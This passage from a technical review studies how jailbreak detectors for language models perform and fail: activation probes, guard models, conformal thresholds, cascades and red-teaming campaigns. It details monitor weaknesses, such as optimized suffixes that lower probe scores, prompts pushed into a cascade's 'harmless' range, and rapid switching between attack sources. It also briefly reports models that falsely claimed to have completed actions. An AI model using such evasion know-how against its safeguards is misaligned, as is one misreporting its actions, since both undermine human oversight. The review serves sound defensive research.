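| AutoDAN | Evolved templates | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | Pieces in one prompt | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
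| IJP | Jailbreaks collected online | 96.3% (0.981) | 93.8% (0.982) | 93.8% (0.985) | 72.5% (0.936) |
| JailJudge | Mixed benchmark prompts | 54.8% (0.895) | 87.6% (0.976) | 55.0% (0.918) | 51.2% (0.923) |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another model | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |
| TAP | Rewriting by another model | 80.0% (0.944) | 92.0% (0.975) | 82.0% (0.955) | 82.0% (0.946) |
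| PAP, GPT-3.5 | Persuasive rewording | 73.7% (0.949) | 68.4% (0.953) | 36.8% (0.913) | 52.6% (0.866) |
| PAP, GPT-4 | Persuasive rewording | 68.2% (0.951) | 72.7% (0.958) | 59.1% (0.940) | 47.7% (0.867) |
| PAP, Llama 2 | Persuasive rewording | 24.3% (0.916) | 40.5% (0.922) | 32.4% (0.860) | 27.0% (0.845) |

The three PAP sets have only 19 to 44 prompts each, so one prompt can move their rates by several points. Rates for the larger families also vary a lot. On Llama 3, MTK ranks the SAA prompt above the benign one in 92% of pairs but flags only 0.2% of SAA prompts.

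A small change in the threshold can greatly change detection of a jailbreak family when the family's scores are bunched just below it. On Llama 2, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%. The SAA suffix seems to lower the scores. In the test with 850 different requests in the SAA template, removing the suffix raised MTK's detection rate from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama 2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama 3.

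A target of 1% is closer to what a deployed system needs, but it cut detection sharply. The table shows average detection rates over the twelve families at targets of 1% and 5%.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
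| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

The best detector can depend on the target false positive rate. On Llama 3, MTK beat the linear probe at 5% but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, since they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.

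At the 1% target, the linear probe caught no SAA prompts on any model. Apart from windowed perplexity, only GradSafe on Vicuna (9.8%) caught more than 0.4%. Windowed perplexity was weak overall but caught all SAA prompts on three models and 25.2% on Vicuna, because the suffixes are improbable text.

Some of these misses are ranking failures that no threshold could fix. The linear probe on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA, not much better than guessing. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* failed similarly, with an AUROC that averaged 0.775 on familiar questions but was between 0.52 and 0.60 on a different question collection.

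### Adding one family to the reference data

If a detector misses a family, the obvious remedy is to add examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK, which stores 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. At each layer, MTK sorts them by how close their activations are to the new prompt's activation, then computes

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

where m_j is the number of malicious examples closer to the prompt than its j-th nearest benign example. Suppose k = 2 and the five nearest examples are malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign, in that order. Then m₁ = 1, m₂ = 3 and r = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, which is the average position of the two benign examples. MTK flags prompts whose values of r across layers are unlike those of benign prompts. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples nearby than benign prompts did, so MTK detects them, if at all, because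 they are unusual and not because they resemble known attacks.

The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with SAA-style prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time for a 5% target. The table gives detection of SAA, then average detection over the other eleven families. Each figure is the mean over three sets of examples.

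| Malicious examples | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-style replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, MTK went from missing nearly all SAA prompts to catching all of them, but detection of the other families fell by six to seven points compared with the control. On Llama 2, SAA detection improved and detection of the other families did not fall. On Mistral, the new examples did not improve SAA detection, and average detection of the other families fell from 41.7% to 9.5%.

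The experiment did not include retraining the linear probe, so the trade-off could be specific to detectors that compare prompts with stored examples. But a similar effect is plausible for a linear probe, because it has to fit one set of weights to every family. After adding new attacks, a developer therefore needs to measure detection of the old families again at the new threshold.

### How many alarms are real

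The cost of a drifting threshold depends on how rare attacks are:

share of alarms that are real = (attacks × detection rate) / (attacks × detection rate + benign prompts × false-alarm rate)

With 100 attacks in a million prompts and a detection rate of 90%, the results at four false-alarm rates are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |
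| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| 1.1% | 11,000 | 0.8% |

A developer who aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would get 0.4% if the rate grew fourfold, as it did for the linear probe on Llama 2 at the 5% target. The bell-curve example gives 1.1%, because a shift of that size multiplies the rate by more when the target is stricter. Better detection would help little, since catching all 100 attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

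Weighting false alarms more heavily than misses, as Kramár and colleagues did, allows for this imbalance but doesn't stop the threshold from drifting.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. For a new prompt x and n benign calibration prompts, it computes

p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

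and flags x if p(x) is at most α. The guarantee requires the new prompt and the calibration prompts to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 999 and α = 1%, the system flags the prompt only if it ranks in the top ten of 1,000, which happens 1% of the time. Ties can only make the rate lower.

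The smallest possible p(x) is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration prompts. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 200 prompts and a 5% target, the true rate for a particular set is typically between about 3.5% and 6.5%.

Tehabsim and colleagues use an almost identical quantile rule, so their results show what happens when real users' prompts aren't exchangeable with the curated ones. A standard correction reweights the calibration data to match the new mix of inputs. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this requires that a given input keep the same label and that the calibration data cover every kind of input in the new traffic. Reweighting can't account for a kind of benign prompt that is absent from the calibration data.

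A new attack family doesn't break the false-alarm guarantee, which concerns only benign prompts, but that guarantee doesn't ensure any level of detection. A developer could instead calibrate on known attacks, setting the threshold so that only 10% of them score below it. This limits the miss rate to about 10%, but only if future attacks are exchangeable with the known ones. Attackers have a strong reason to switch to new methods when the known ones stop working, which would violate that assumption.

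### Testing a stream for an unseen source

Qian and colleagues use conformal p-values to test whether a stream of attacks comes from a method the developer already knows. They call an attack method applied to a particular model an attack source. Their main monitor, Persist-3, works in four steps:

1. It compresses the activation of each new prompt to at most 32 numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each known source, taking that source's spread into account.
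2. For each known source, it computes a p-value from the share of the source's calibration prompts that are at least as far from the centre.
3. It converts each p-value to −ln p, which is large for untypical prompts, and averages this evidence over the last ten prompts.
4. It takes the smallest average among the known sources and raises an alarm if this stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

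Taking the smallest average prevents an alarm when an attacker only switches between known methods. Suppose a stream's typical p-values are 0.5 for one of two known sources and 0.01 for the other. The evidence (−ln p) is 0.69 and 4.6, and the smaller value is well below the threshold of about 2.4. A new method with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 gives 3.9 and 4.6, which both exceed the threshold, so the stream matches neither known source and triggers an alarm.

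The p-values are valid under exchangeability, and Qian and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. If the last 12 prompts all came from the same known source, the probability of an alarm at that moment is at most about

exp(−22 (τ − μ)² / b²)

where τ is the threshold, μ is the average evidence against the true source, and b = ln(n + 1) for n calibration prompts. With τ = 2.386, μ = 1 and n = 100, the limit is about 14%. In practice, none of the 1,835 test streams from a single known source triggered an alarm. The low rate comes from tuning τ on validation streams, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a particular rate for a threshold chosen that way.

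The main tests held out each of eleven attack methods in turn. Each long stream had 1,000 prompts and switched from a known to an unseen source halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams (95% confidence interval 33.5% to 62.7%). SR-DKW, a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%.

Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2, using ten held-out sources, and added each monitor to an existing detector. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review, which they assumed would stop the attack.

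| Existing detector | Attacks blocked alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The monitors escalated an additional 8.0% to 16.1% of the prompts in these streams and stopped between five and eight additional attacks per 100 extra escalations. Escalating more prompts can never reduce the number blocked, so a fairer test would compare them with a simpler monitor that raises equally many alarms. Qian and colleagues did try a simpler monitor, a running average of the existing detector's own score. It blocked no additional attacks, but they had set it under stricter alarm limits.

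The monitor does worst on new methods that resemble known ones. Across the eleven held-out methods, detection correlated at 0.98 with distance from the nearest known source. Rapid switching between sources also weakens the monitor. When streams alternated between known and unseen sources every three prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in only 8% of the unseen segments, although 61% of the streams had at least one such alarm.

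The monitor's thresholds don't carry over to longer streams either. With a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5% on short validation streams, SR-DKW raised no false alarms on streams of 40 prompts but raised them on 14.8% of streams of 1,000 prompts. For Persist-3, the rate rose from 0.05% to 1.0%.

The largest obstacle to using such a monitor is that it was tested only on streams of attacks. In the traffic described above, ten consecutive prompts would almost always be benign, and benign prompts probably don't resemble any known attack source, so the monitor might raise alarms constantly. A developer would first have to pick out suspected attacks and send only those to the monitor, so any attack missed at that step would never reach it.

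### Keeping a detector current

Developers can respond to changing traffic in several ways, each with a blind spot.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on recent traffic | A false-alarm rate that has drifted | A fall in detection |
| Separate thresholds by language or length | High false-alarm rates hidden in the average | Differences within a group |
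| Alarms for changes in the scores | An outdated threshold that nobody has noticed | New attacks that are too rare to change the totals |
| Retraining on recent examples | A poor ranking | Attacks that nobody has labelled |

Resetting the threshold is enough if the detector still separates the two classes. *SpecGuard* (2026), for example, detects backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) by measuring how often the model accepts tokens proposed by a smaller one. The normal acceptance rate differed between chat, maths, code and summarization, so a threshold set on one could be wrong for another. But the average rate for triggered inputs was far below the normal range of all four.

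Recent traffic also contains unlabelled attacks. If there are 100 per million prompts, they barely affect a threshold set to flag 1,000 per million (0.1%). But an attacker could send 1,000 blatant prompts per million that score higher than everything else. These would account for all the flagged prompts, and the new threshold would be too high to catch any subtler attack.

Separate thresholds for each language or prompt length can correct high false-alarm rates that the overall rate hides. Suppose 95% of benign prompts are in English, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 5% are in Swahili, with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is just under 1%. Separate thresholds need more calibration data, however. With 20 languages and five ranges of length, there are 100 groups, and a conformal target of 0.1% in each requires at least 999 benign prompts per group, or 99,900 in total. An attacker can also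 choose the language or length in which the detector is weakest.

The simplest drift alarm counts how many prompts the detector flags. In the example with 100 attacks per million, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about 1,090 prompts a day, and the count varies by about 33 by chance. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.4%, the count jumps to about 4,090, which is easy to notice. If the attackers switch to a method the detector misses completely, the count falls to about 1,000, a drop that a slight change in benign traffic could produce or hide.

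Retraining a probe can improve its ranking of inputs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the evaluation datasets stood in for deployment data, and fine-tuning a probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from them raised its AUROC. But half of these examples were high-stakes, and a developer facing a new attack may have no labelled examples of it.

*JailbreaksOverTime* tested retraining without new human labels. It used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The miss rate of a text classifier trained on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions raised the detection rate over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and retraining on true labels did no better.

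These conditions favoured self-labelling. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity on a website, so new templates spread gradually and then recurred. The researchers expect the method to fail on a completely new technique, such as optimized suffixes. If the classifier confidently labels such an attack benign, the attack enters the next week's training data with that label.

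## Probes compared with separate guard models

Instead of retraining a probe that misses new attacks, a developer can switch to a guard model or run both.

A guard model has its own parameters, so its developer can fine-tune all of them to detect misuse, replace the guard without changing the monitored model, and give it a written policy to apply. An attack that shifts the monitored model's activations does not directly affect the guard model. However, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes inference about 25% more expensive.

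A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, and it can use information the monitored model has extracted from the input, such as the meaning of a cipher that a smaller guard model can't decode. But it is also affected by the monitored model's mistakes. If a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, the probe gets that misleading representation as its input.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compares probes with separate guard models on older open models. It used 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with one optimized suffix, and inside framing sentences that a search algorithm chose separately for each request. The table shows the share of requests each detector blocked.

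| Detector | Vicuna: plain | Vicuna: suffix | Vicuna: framing | Llama 2: plain | Llama 2: suffix | Llama 2: framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model (8 billion parameters) | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The guard model's rates are the same in both halves because it never uses the monitored model. When the attacker knew the defence and searched for prompts to get past it, 74% of attempts succeeded against Vicuna alone, 73% against Vicuna with the middle-layer probe, and 3% against Vicuna with the guard model. The guard model's test was somewhat easier because the search checked candidate prompts against it only at intervals, as checking every one would have taken too much compute. The guard model also screened the replies. Against a different attack, in which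 a language model rewrote its own prompts, 19% of attempts got past the guard model.

Guard models can in principle reason over text, but most give a verdict in a single pass. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested probes and guard models that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a 90-day limit on keeping personal data. Deleting the rule, shuffling it or replacing it with another left the accuracy of every probe and guard model about the same. This is unsurprising for guard models like Llama Guard 3, which never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it and cited the correct clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when a permissive clause replaced the original. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, and that makes a guard model slower and more expensive. The tests concern regulation rather than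 jailbreaks, but a misuse policy is also a written rule, and dual-use questions often depend on its details.

### When the probe has seen the test data

Many published comparisons favor the probe by training it on the same dataset used for testing. *Safety Beyond the Interface* does this for all three of its benchmarks and copies the guard models' scores from other publications. The table shows F1 scores.

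| Detector | Parameters | BeaverTails | AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12.6 million | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| BeaverDam | 7 billion | 89.9 | not reported |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 86.7 | not reported |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | not reported | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 71.8 | 76.8 |

The probe beats WildGuard by 1.6 points on AEGIS 2.0, a lead that its familiarity with the dataset could easily explain. F1 scores also depend on each detector's threshold, and the detectors were not compared at matched false-alarm rates. On the third benchmark, WildJailbreak, the probe's F1 score is 99%, but there is no guard model score to compare it with. The researchers had also removed all the disguised prompts from that benchmark because they wanted to classify intent rather than detect jailbreaks. None of the three results measures transfer to an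 unseen attack family.

Sadhu and colleagues provide a rough measure of this advantage. Their detector is a simple probe that scores an activation along the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts. After calibration on a compliance dataset, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 on that dataset, compared with 0.908 for Qwen3Guard and 0.875 for WildGuard, neither of which was tuned on it. When they left the dataset out of calibration, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.783, below both guard models. It averaged 0.728 over eleven left-out datasets, the same as a classifier that only counted words.

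### Transfer to unseen datasets

The comparison in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is fairer because the probes and the fine-tuned language models were trained on the same synthetic data and tested on the same new datasets. Both were trained to detect high-stakes conversations rather than jailbreaks, so the results concern transfer in general.

The researchers trained probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared the probes with language models that they had fine-tuned on the same messages or only prompted to classify. The six test sets included medical records, conversations with AI assistants and social media posts. The researchers had used development data from four of these sets to choose between designs, but had used no data from the other two.

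The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It needed about 16,000 operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion. A prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better, but the paper gives its average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of its lead is unclear. The probe was further behind at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

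The probes transferred unevenly to the two entirely new datasets. On Aya Redteaming, a multilingual collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies, they beat every language model except Llama-3.3-70B. On Mental Health, a collection of social media posts, they did worse than almost all the language models, and the researchers don't know why. The fine-tuned models didn't transfer reliably either. Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on both datasets, and both models' results varied a lot with the random seed.

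Hand-written tests revealed some of the probe's weaknesses. It flagged a harmless message about an emergency exit because of the word "emergency", and it could miss unethical requests phrased in ethical language. Placing a high-stakes request after an ordinary one also lowered its score. The researchers didn't report the same tests for the language models, which may share some of these weaknesses.

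The probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on a few labelled examples from the test domains. The researchers gave the language models no such examples, so this result shows that a probe is easy to adapt, but not that it adapts better than a guard model would.

### Reusing the monitored model's layers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with guard models of four sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained all the detectors on the same synthetic prompts to identify requests for help with biological weapons. They also tested a compromise between a probe and a guard model, in which they copied the monitored model's final layer and retrained only that copy as a classifier.

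| Detector | Assumed cost, as a share of the monitored model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean pooling | 0.1% | Below a guard model with 0.6% of the cost |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between guard models with 2% and 9% of the cost |
| Probe on an added question about biological harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | Level with or slightly above a guard model with 25% of the cost |

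Most of these costs are illustrative, because the models' exact designs are confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

On data like its training data, the retrained layer had about the same loss as some guard models, but it did far better than they did on the test set. This is some evidence that reusing a large model helps with unfamiliar inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a detector built on a larger model generalizes better, even if it fits its training data no better.

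About 4,000 of the test attacks came from a fixed set of dangerous questions, rewritten with some disguises seen in training and some not. Another 2,500 came from red teamers who had obtained harmful replies from Claude 3.5 models. The published scores combine all of these attacks, so they don't show how much worse each detector did on the unseen disguises. The red teamers didn't know about the probes, so they couldn't adapt to them.

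### Training a probe to monitor replies

Attackers can get past a classifier that screens only prompts by scattering a request through a longer text, or by making the model answer in code words that only make sense alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore uses exchange classifiers, which score the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it.

This complicates training, because each exchange has only one label. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the score of the shared opening towards 0.5, although it contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. The first replaces each token's score with the average over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm:

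z̄[t] = (z[t] + z[t−1] + … + z[t−15]) / 16

The second weights the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

w[t] = e^(z̄[t]) / (the sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens)

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, the penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. Their plain average is 2.70, mostly because of the harmless opening. The weighted penalty is only 0.06, so training doesn't force the probe to score the opening as harmful. If the exchange is benign, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighting raises the penalty from 1.03 to 3.04.

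The probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It was trained on scores from a guard model fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, although ordinary labels worked about as well. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged it.

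With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. Its miss rate may be higher, because an attack the probe misses still fails if the reply isn't harmful. The probe did almost as well as a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a guard model about a third of that size. Removing either of the two training changes made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. Probes that read fewer layers also let more attacks through. But the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the guard models did, so detectors with the same refusal rate on WildChat can affect scientists differently.

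None of the exchanges came from red teamers whose work had gone into the training data, so the prompts were new. The methods may not have been new, since different people often use the same tricks. The set was also fixed, so nobody could adjust an attack after the probe flagged it.

### Combining a probe with a guard model

Two detectors help each other only if they miss different attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* states this as a formula. If two detectors have miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

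share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one detector misses 20% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the share of attacks that get past both is 2% if the misses are independent and 8% if their correlation is 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that probes and guard models complement each other. In Fomin's tests, the probe caught many more jailbreaks than Llama Guard but far fewer plain harmful requests. On the fixed red-teaming set, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku guard model's scores than the two guard models' scores agreed with each other. They also took a weighted average of the raw scores for each pair of detectors. Together, the probe and the Haiku guard model let through clearly fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two guard models helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights on the test data,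 which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well.

Adding detectors does not always stop more attacks. In the layered-safeguards study, 75% of the attacker's attempts on Vicuna succeeded against the two probes together, compared with 73% against the better probe alone. Extra detectors also add false alarms. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, more than the 60% expected from combining their separate refusals.

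### How a cascade works

A cascade runs the guard model only when the probe is unsure. The simplest version has two thresholds on the probe's score:

- Below the lower threshold, the system lets the input through.
- Above the upper threshold, it blocks the input.
- Between the two, it runs the guard model and follows its verdict.

The average cost per benign input is

cost = cost of the probe + (share of benign inputs sent to the guard model) × (cost of the guard model)

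Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the monitored model, the guard model uses 25% as much, and 5% of benign inputs fall between the thresholds. The cascade then uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35% as much compute as the monitored model, about 19 times less than running the guard model on every input. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini cascade saved even more.

Both the savings and the detection of new attacks depend on the probe. Suppose 100 attacks come from a family in the probe's training data, another 100 come from an unseen family, and the guard model catches 90% of the attacks that reach it.

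| Number of attacks | Known family | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|
| Probe lets through | 5 | 60 |
| Probe blocks | 55 | 10 |
| Probe sends to the guard model | 40 | 30 |
| Guard model blocks | 36 | 27 |
| Cascade catches in total | 91 | 37 |
| Guard model alone would catch | 90 | 90 |

The cascade does as well as the guard model alone on the known attack family, but it misses most attacks from the unseen family. Even a perfect guard model would raise the number caught there only from 37 to 40. Testing the cascade only on known attacks would not reveal this weakness.

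Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the weaker detector to score a prompt as clearly harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger one. The search attack on Vicuna suggests that this is feasible, since it moved all 300 prompts into the middle-layer probe's score range for benign prompts. A developer can send more inputs to the guard model by reducing the lower threshold, but if 20% of benign inputs then went to it, the overhead in the example would rise to 5.1%. Sending the guard model a random 1% of the inputs that the probe lets through would add only about 0.25%. That wouldn't stop many attacks, but it could reveal a new method that attackers use often.

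Rules for choosing the uncertain cases can also fail on real traffic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the system sent the inputs closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores. When it sent on 40% of inputs, the system matched a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that processed all of them. But half of the test inputs were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the median is the score of a typical harmless prompt, and the rule would mostly send harmless prompts to the language model. The researchers advise against using this rule in deployment.

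### The production cascade and its red-teaming

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has one threshold on the probe, which monitors every exchange. Below it, the exchange continues. Above it, the system runs a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard model)

A score of 4 from the probe and −1 from the guard model gives a combined score of 1.75. The guard model's score can therefore outweigh a mildly elevated probe score, but the probe's score still affects the result. Because the probe keeps scoring as the reply grows, it may still detect an attack whose prompt looked harmless.

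Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, and the system flagged 0.05%. They also offered red teamers rewards of up to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, each in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would. The table compares four successive systems.

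| System | Compute cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard models for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard model for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a guard model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

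There is good evidence that replacing the small guard model at the front of the cascade with a probe cut compute by a factor of eight. The refusal rate stayed low, though it was higher than in the previous cascade.

The evidence for better robustness is weaker. The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but with only one found, the difference could easily be luck. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two guard models, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions over the course of the campaigns. A safer conclusion is that adding the probe didn't make the system noticeably easier to break.

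This is still the most relevant test of new attacks, because the red teamers could revise attacks that failed. They spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the reward programme found such jailbreaks for the cascade of two guard models, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the programme probably didn't uncover every weakness. The published results also don't show whether the one successful attack got past the probe or only past the combined score.

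## Must a model represent harm in order to produce it?

Red teaming measures how often attackers get past a probe, but it can't settle whether the next attack has to leave a trace that a probe could detect. The hope behind activation monitoring is that it does, because a model can't help with a harmful task without processing that task. This argument rests on four premises:

- Content: to give harmful help, the model must represent the content of that help.
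- Judgement: the model must also represent that the content is harmful.
- Location: this signal of harm must be present at the layer and tokens the probe uses.
- Direction: the signal must lie along a direction that the probe learned from known attacks.

Even if most attacks satisfy each condition, far fewer may satisfy all four. Suppose 98% of attacks satisfy Content, 90% of those satisfy Judgement, 70% of those satisfy Location and 80% of those satisfy Direction. The probe then has a usable signal of harm for only about 49% of attacks. It may catch some of the rest through attack marks or surface cues, but an attacker can change those while keeping the same request.

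A low detection rate on a new attack family doesn't show which premise failed. Each premise needs its own test, and the benign prompts in these tests should use the same disguise as the attacks.

| Premise | Test |
|---|---|
| Content | Can any probe recover what the request is about? |
| Judgement | Can a probe trained on this attack family separate harmful from benign requests at any layer or token? |
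| Location | Can such a probe still do so at the layer and tokens used in deployment? |
| Direction | Does a probe trained only on other families do as well there? |

### What activations can add to the text

A model computes its activations from the text, using fixed parameters, so they can't contain more information about a particular request than the text does. Let X be the text, A the activations and Y the answer to whether the request is harmful. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

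I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X)

The model's parameters contribute general knowledge, such as what a chemical does, but a text classifier can have that knowledge too. In principle, a text classifier can always match a probe, because it could run a copy of the monitored model. The probe's advantage is that the model may already have computed something that is hard to extract directly from the words.

Suppose there are only four requests. Installing an alarm and disabling spyware are benign, while disabling an alarm and installing spyware are harmful. A classifier that gives each word a weight and flags totals above t would need

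install + alarm < t and disable + spyware < t

disable + alarm > t and install + spyware > t

Adding the first pair of inequalities shows that the four weights total less than 2t, and adding the second pair shows that they total more than 2t, so no such weights exist. If the model has computed a number that is 1 for a harmful combination and 0 for a benign one, a probe needs only that number. But training rewards a model for predicting text and giving good answers, not for helping a monitor, and the probe can't use this number on requests for which the model hasn't computed it.

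### Content

The most secure premise is that the model represents the content of the request. Instructions that work for a particular task have to depend on the task, so the activations must contain information about it by the time the model writes the instructions. This also applies to encoded requests, which the model has to decode at some point to answer.

Even if a model must represent the information it needs to produce a harmful output, that information doesn't have to be present at the end of the prompt or include the user's purpose. For example, a model asked to reverse the letters of a document needs to represent the letters but not their meaning.

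A reply can also appear harmful without much content. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) describes models that reinforcement learning had made compliant with harmful requests. These models also claimed to have completed actions they could not take and invented facts about things that don't exist. An evaluator who counts every compliant reply as harmful help would include some that are useless to an attacker.

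### Judgement

There is good evidence that models represent familiar kinds of harm. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu et al., 2024) trained probes on AdvBench requests and safe versions that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as protecting personal information instead of stealing it. Accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B. The matched topics make this more convincing than a comparison with unrelated instructions, although the probes could still be relying on verbs such as "steal" and "protect".

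A model can also comply while this signal is still present. The attack in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* writes the opening of the reply and leaves the signal in the prompt intact. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites 2026 work by Qin and colleagues in which role-playing models gave harmful answers while acknowledging the risk in their reasoning.

A model doesn't logically need to judge instructions harmful in order to write them. Models probably learn to represent danger because texts about dangerous subjects often mention warnings, crimes or injuries, and safety training then reinforces the association. Where those associations are missing, a model could produce harmful instructions without representing the harm.

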